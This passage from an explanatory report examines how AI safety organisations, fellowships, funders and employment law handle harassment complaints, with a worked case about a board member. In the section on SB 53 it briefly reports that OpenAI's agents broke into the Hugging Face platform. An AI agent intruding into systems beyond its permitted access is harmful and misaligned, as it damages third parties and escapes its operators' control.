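A complainant should be able to turn a stored account into an ordinary complaint at any time, as Ayres and Unkovic recommend. They also worry that officials who come to expect matched complaints might take single ones less seriously. Anyone could then, in effect, harass one person without consequences.

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show how severe punishment could discourage people from reporting abuse. In their model, an offender who faces a severe punishment has less reason to abuse a second person after abusing one, because two accusations would be dangerous. Each complainant therefore assumes there probably isn't another and becomes less willing to report. The authorities learn almost nothing from reports, and abuse is common. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find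 the same problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence.

One of their remedies is a lighter punishment. This is surprising, but it fits one commenter's view, after the Cotton-Barratt case, that disproportionate reactions discourage reporting. But the model assumes that offenders calculate how many people they can safely abuse. An escrow would have a better chance of catching someone who makes advances when drunk at every conference, because that person isn't making such calculations.

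### Fair hearings and friends on the panel

Neither the factory experiment nor the escrow simulation tests how people behave once a case reaches a decision. A small community would want to know whether people accused of misconduct accept a penalty more readily after a fair hearing, and whether decision-makers are more lenient with their friends.

The case reports suggest that both effects exist. Jeremy Howard objected strongly to the JupyterCon committee's procedure, and 38 Harvard professors publicly supported John Comaroff. But Howard thought the committee was wrong about the talk, so his anger does not show how he would have reacted to the same conclusion after a proper interview. The professors may have had reasons other than friendship.

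Settling either question with real cases would take a long time. Suppose panels find 70% of strangers responsible but only 50% of friends in otherwise similar cases. A researcher would need about 93 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Python Software Foundation's working group dealt with 16 issues in 2024. At that rate, collecting enough cases would take more than 11 years, even if half of them involved friends.

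An experiment with invented cases would be quicker. Volunteers from the community could read the same case file and decide whether the conduct broke the rules, with the respondent described at random as a stranger to them or a close friend. To study fair procedure, other volunteers could imagine being banned either before or after a chance to reply, and say whether they would accept the ban or appeal. Imagining a ban is much less painful than receiving one, so the answers would be a better guide to which procedure people prefer than to how they would react to a real ban.

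## How AI safety organisations handle complaints now

AI safety organisations have to choose their procedures without such experiments, and most are probably too small to learn much from their own cases. In late 2026 the field consists mostly of small non-profits, shared offices, short fellowships, events and a few big funders, alongside the AI companies. A researcher may deal with all of these in a month, and each has authority over a different part of their life.

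### Who can receive a complaint

| Setting | Who can usually receive a complaint | Where it may have nowhere to go |
|---|---|---|
| Small non-profit | A manager, the chief executive or the board | The respondent is the chief executive or a board member |
| Shared office | The office's staff and each person's employer | The respondent is a visitor without an employer |
| Fellowship | Programme staff and the host organisation | The mentor works elsewhere, or the programme has ended |
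| Event | The organisers | The incident happened at a private party afterwards |
| Grant | The funder | The respondent works for the funder or advises it |
| Shared house | The police, if it may be a crime, or a community health team | Nobody can make the housemates answer questions |

MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, combines several of these settings. Its ten-week programme in autumn 2026 gave each fellow $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, so a fellow who left early to avoid someone could have lost both their income and their housing. Mentors come from organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A programme can stop working with a mentor, but only the mentor's employer can discipline them.

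A fellow also has good reason to fear a lukewarm reference. In an earlier cohort, MATS decided who could stay for a four-month extension based largely on mentors' endorsements and outside funding. MATS now funds the extension itself, and about three-quarters of fellows continue, according to its announcement for summer 2026. A ten-week fellowship can also end well before a complaint is settled, since the American Geophysical Union's procedure can take about four months just to reach its board. A programme therefore needs rules that let it finish a case after one or both people have left.

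The same people often run several of these organisations. The chief executive of MATS also sits on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, awards grants through the funding platform Manifund, and advises five other organisations. LISA's entry in the Charity Commission register, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, listed five trustees in September 2025, including the heads of MATS and of FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also runs events. Holding several posts is normal in a small field and implies no misconduct. But if a fellow based at LISA complained about MATS, one of LISA's five trustees would have to step aside from the case.

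The Constellation Institute runs a research centre in Berkeley and supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI as well as its own. Its head of human resources handles employee relations, among other work. Constellation also hosts visiting researchers and new organisations, whose staff it doesn't employ. Its home page and staff page don't include a code of conduct or complaints procedure for these guests. Constellation may well give them one when they arrive, but a researcher deciding whether to come can't check it on those pages.

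### What organisations publish

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, has the most detailed procedure in a small sample of published policies. Under its *Sexual Harassment Policy*, a safeguarding contact or deputy acknowledges a report within three working days. The contact can separate people, change their accommodation or suspend someone from community spaces while assessing the complaint. PauseAI bans retaliation against anyone who takes part in a case, and the contact checks on the person affected after the initial response. PauseAI also warns that people may guess who complained even if it withholds the name.

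The same contact receives the complaint, investigates it and decides the outcome, consulting senior leaders where appropriate. Complaints about the contact or a senior leader should go to an outside adviser or board member, but the policy lists that person as "to be confirmed", even though it says an independent route must always be available. Complainants who are unhappy with the outcome should go to the same unnamed person, and the policy gives respondents no appeal.

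PauseAI also risks repeating a mistake from JupyterCon. The contact speaks to the respondent during the investigation, but the policy only provides for a summary of the allegations later, if formal action is needed. A respondent could therefore give an interview before learning what the complaint is about. Providing the summary before the interview would have no downside, as long as the contact had already secured any messages that the respondent might delete.

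AI Safety South Africa, a network of people in the field, gives complainants more choice. Its *Code of Conduct* (March 2026) lets them report through a form, anonymously if they wish, or to a community health contact, an external contact or the executive director. The external contact is partly for complaints about the core team. But appeals go to the director, who may have received the original report. Sending appeals to the external contact instead would solve this. The code also has no rule against retaliation, and it tells members to avoid activities that could damage the network's reputation, which a complainant might take as a ban on speaking publicly.

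A separate *Code of Conduct* makes the non-profit Cape Institute for Safe AI responsible for community health in both its own spaces and the network's. Such a clause is useful to any group that shares staff or events with another, because it keeps each from assuming that the other is dealing with a complaint.

Rules for courses and events tend to be simpler. BlueDot Impact's *Policies* for its AI safety courses allow warnings and bans for unnecessary rudeness. The AI Security Forum's *Code of Conduct* for its 2024 event bans harassment, bullying and excessive drinking. PauseAI's general *Code of Conduct* requires a safeguarding contact to be present at large events that last more than a day, and people must know who it is.

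Organisers of invitation-only events can exclude people without explanation. More than 200 people attended FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. FAR.AI's *Events Expression of Interest Form* says that its programmes are invite-only and that applicants shouldn't expect a reply. That is reasonable when demand is high, but someone left out because of a complaint, or in retaliation for making one, couldn't tell their exclusion from an ordinary rejection. Organisers could keep a private record of exclusions for conduct and let an outsider check it once a year.

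### After Effective Ventures

Several projects, including CEA and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used to be legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), so a ban like Owen Cotton-Barratt's applied to all of them. EV could also discipline an employee of one project after a complaint from someone at another.

As the projects became independent, each took over these decisions. A complainant may now have to tell the same story to several organisations, and a respondent banned by one can still work for another. The break-up also has some advantages, since one board's mistake no longer affects every project, and a charity can ask another charity's staff to investigate complaints about its leaders. But the charities have to agree in advance on who would investigate and what information they may share. Most AI safety organisations were never part of EV and had no shared authority before the break-up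 either.

### A call for incident reports

On 25 October 2026, Lorenz, Sarah Gokhale and Geetha, who gives only her first name, asked people to tell them about sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination in AI safety and effective altruism. They say they have heard many first-hand accounts of reporting systems that did not work or did not exist. They plan to draft an open letter to organisations and recommend policies, including guidance on conflicts of interest and standards for events and shared offices. They also want funders to make minimum standards a condition of grants, and name Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Future of Life Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

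Each account starts with a 30-minute call. People can describe something that happened to them, something they saw, or an incident for which they have evidence. They must identify themselves to the person they speak to, and they decide what the organisers may share and with whom. For example, someone could let the organisers name an organisation to others in the community but not in a public post. People can change their minds at any time. The organisers would break confidentiality only if there were an imminent threat to someone's safety, in which case they would warn the person in danger.

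Complainants can also ask to stay anonymous to the other two organisers. But all three can read the sign-up form, which requires a name and email address, so complainants would need to arrange anonymity before filling it in.

The organisers disclose that Gokhale runs events at Coefficient Giving, one of the funders they want to persuade, and that Lorenz works on events at FAR.AI. Lorenz was also the complainant in the CEA case, and Gokhale says she left CEA because of how it handled the case. All three organisers are acting in a personal capacity and without funding. Their experience may make it easier for complainants to trust them, but someone with a complaint about FAR.AI or Coefficient Giving might prefer a person with no connection to either. The organisers hope to offer one or two other people later.

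The collection is still in progress. It won't measure how common harassment is, because people choose whether to take part, nobody knows how many saw the request, and a complainant and a witness may describe the same incident. It could still show which failures recur, such as fellows having nobody to tell. If a participant names an organisation, a funder should hear that organisation's reply before changing a grant. No public response from the four funders had surfaced by early December.

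### Should funders enforce standards?

A funder can set rules on misconduct for dozens of employers by adding one paragraph to its grant agreements. Some science funders already set such rules. Since 2018, the US National Science Foundation has required universities to report when they find that the lead researcher on a grant committed harassment, or put that person on leave because of an allegation. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, requires the institutions it supports to have a policy on bullying and harassment, and can withdraw funding or bar someone from applying. Both leave the investigation to the employer.

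Involving funders in complaints would give more power to people in AI safety who already have a lot of it. A funder's staff may be friends with the respondent, have recommended the grant or be respondents themselves. An organisation that gets most of its money from one foundation finds it hard to refuse that foundation's questions about a case. A grant officer who reads a complaint may later assess an application from the complainant, whose name they should never have been given.

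Funders could also make organisations less willing to record complaints. If a charity expects to lose money whenever it reports a case, its leaders will want the complainant to settle things informally. A funder that treats every rise in reports as bad news would make this worse.

Funders can avoid most of these problems if they check procedures and don't get involved in individual cases. A grant agreement could require a named outside contact, a written recusal rule, an appeal to someone not involved in the original decision, and a ban on retaliation. An independent body could check these safeguards and tell the funder only whether the organisation complies. The funder would need the same safeguards for complaints about its own staff and advisers, and grantees should be able to complain without going through their grant officer.

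Funders could probably help most by adding a shared pool of money for outside investigators. Suppose 50 small organisations each have a 10% chance of needing an outside investigation in a given year, and each investigation takes 100 hours at $300 an hour. They would need about five investigations a year, costing $150,000 in total, or $3,000 per organisation. An organisation paying alone would have to find $30,000 at short notice. Several funders could contribute to the pool, but none of them should choose the investigator.

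### What employment law requires

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 makes employers responsible for harassment by their staff at work unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. It also bans retaliation (legally, "victimisation"). Since October 2024, the Worker Protection Act 2023 has required employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment before anyone complains. If an employee wins a harassment case and the employer breached this duty, a tribunal can raise the compensation by up to 25%. The document about a CEA employee began to circulate weeks after this duty took effect.

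Since April 2026, under the Employment Rights Act 2025, a worker who reports sexual harassment can qualify for the legal protection given to whistleblowers. The government scheduled two bigger changes under the Act for October 2026. One raises employers' duty to prevent sexual harassment from taking "reasonable steps" to taking "all reasonable steps". The other makes employers liable when outsiders harass their staff, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. In AI safety, those outsiders could include a visiting funder, another tenant of a shared office or a mentor from an AI company.

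These rules apply to employers of any size. They cover employees and many contractors, but usually not volunteers. Whether they cover a fellow who receives a stipend depends on what the fellow agreed to do and who controls their work. The Equality Act has separate rules for vocational training that may help some fellows.

In the United States, Title VII's ban on job discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, so it does not cover a non-profit of eight people. For an employer with 15 to 100 employees, federal law caps compensation for emotional harm and punitive damages at $50,000 combined.

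California protects more people. Its ban on harassment applies to employers with even one employee and also covers unpaid interns, volunteers and contractors. A separate law lets people sue over severe or pervasive sexual harassment in a professional relationship. It lists investors as an example and can apply to someone who offers to help a person make professional connections, so it might cover a grant-maker or mentor who has never employed the complainant.

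A complainant can use these laws to win compensation, often long after the event, but still depends on the organisation for immediate changes, such as a different desk.

### Why a hotline for AI dangers may not help

In AI safety, an "incident report" is often about an AI system's misbehaviour rather than a person's. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, for example, uses the term this way. Leading AI companies have channels for staff to raise concerns about such dangers, and a complainant could easily assume that these channels also handle harassment.

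California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most powerful AI models. The law forbids retaliation against them for reporting a concern if they have good reason to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sexual harassment by a manager does not meet this definition. Most AI safety non-profits don't train such models, so SB 53 does not apply to them.

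The law's thresholds are high even for failures of AI systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

Harassment policies could copy one feature of SB 53. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Senior officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, but the company need not send them to an officer or director accused in the report. A similar rule would improve PauseAI's policy and the South African code.

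The companies' policies vary in scope. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with dangerous AI capabilities, gave staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024 and has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The code of conduct of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, covers ordinary misconduct and bans harassment and retaliation. A fellow with a complaint about a mentor would need to know whether the mentor's company investigates what its staff do on outside programmes. Companies that lend mentors to a fellowship could specify this in their agreement with the fellowship.

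A safety researcher may also have both kinds of complaint, for example that a manager harassed them and hid a dangerous test result. They should put each complaint in writing to the right channel, because the company could otherwise investigate one and overlook the other. California law separately protects employees who report harassment, so the researcher doesn't need to present the harassment as an AI danger.

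### A complaint about a board member

Suppose a non-profit in Berkeley has 30 employees and one research fellow on a six-month stipend. The fellow says a board member made repeated sexual advances in the office and, after the fellow refused, hinted that the fellowship would not be renewed. The board member denies it, and there were no witnesses. The board member also advises the foundation that pays most of the non-profit's costs.

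The fellow would normally complain to the operations manager, who reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board. Everyone in this chain has a reason to fear the respondent or the foundation. Each of the four designs would change some of this.

**A community health team** like CEA's handles intake well. The fellow can talk to someone outside the non-profit and decide whether the complaint goes any further. If the same foundation also funds the team, the team has an institutional conflict of interest and needs an outside opinion. The investigation is likely to stall, because the team has no authority over the board member or the non-profit. The team could still warn the foundation or ask CEA to bar the respondent from conferences, but the respondent might not get to reply first. If the fellow refuses to let anyone speak to the respondent, the team can do very little, because describing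 the complaint would identify the only fellow in the office.

**A university-style procedure** would have to be voluntary, because Title IX probably doesn't apply to this non-profit. It would get the fellow prompt support, such as a different supervisor, and give both people a proper hearing. But it needs at least three independent officials, and all 30 employees depend on the foundation's money, so the non-profit would have to hire outsiders. The respondent could also choose a senior foundation employee as an adviser, who would then question the fellow. Even after a finding, only people authorised by the non-profit's bylaws could remove a board member, and they may be the respondent's colleagues.

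Open-source rules differ on who should decide a complaint. Under the Python Software Foundation's rules, another board member fills in when too many responders have conflicts of interest, but here every board member is a colleague of the respondent. Rust's standby moderators would be a better model. The non-profit could agree on three outsiders before any complaint is made, so that the board could not pick them to suit the case. Unlike Rust's group, they would have to judge the facts as well as the procedure. They should also hear from both people before voting, because the case depends on two conflicting accounts.

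**A professional society** may have to reject the fellow's complaint at intake. The respondent might not be a member, and a society with rules like the American Geophysical Union's would refer a complaint about conduct in an office back to the employer. The society could add its own sanction if the non-profit made a finding, but the respondent might resign from the board first. If the advances had happened at the society's own conference, it could appoint a panel from other institutions and ban the respondent from future meetings, though the process might take four months of a six-month fellowship.

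None of these bodies can end the respondent's role as an adviser to the foundation. Suppose the non-profit upholds the complaint and the foundation cuts its next grant by a third. The adviser may have caused the cut, or the foundation may have preferred other projects. The non-profit could reduce the risk of retaliation by asking for a clause in the grant agreement before accepting the money. The clause would exclude the adviser from discussions about the non-profit while a complaint is open and until the foundation has made its next funding decision. If the foundation then reduced the grant, it would have to give its reasons to a reviewer whom both sides had chosen when they signed.
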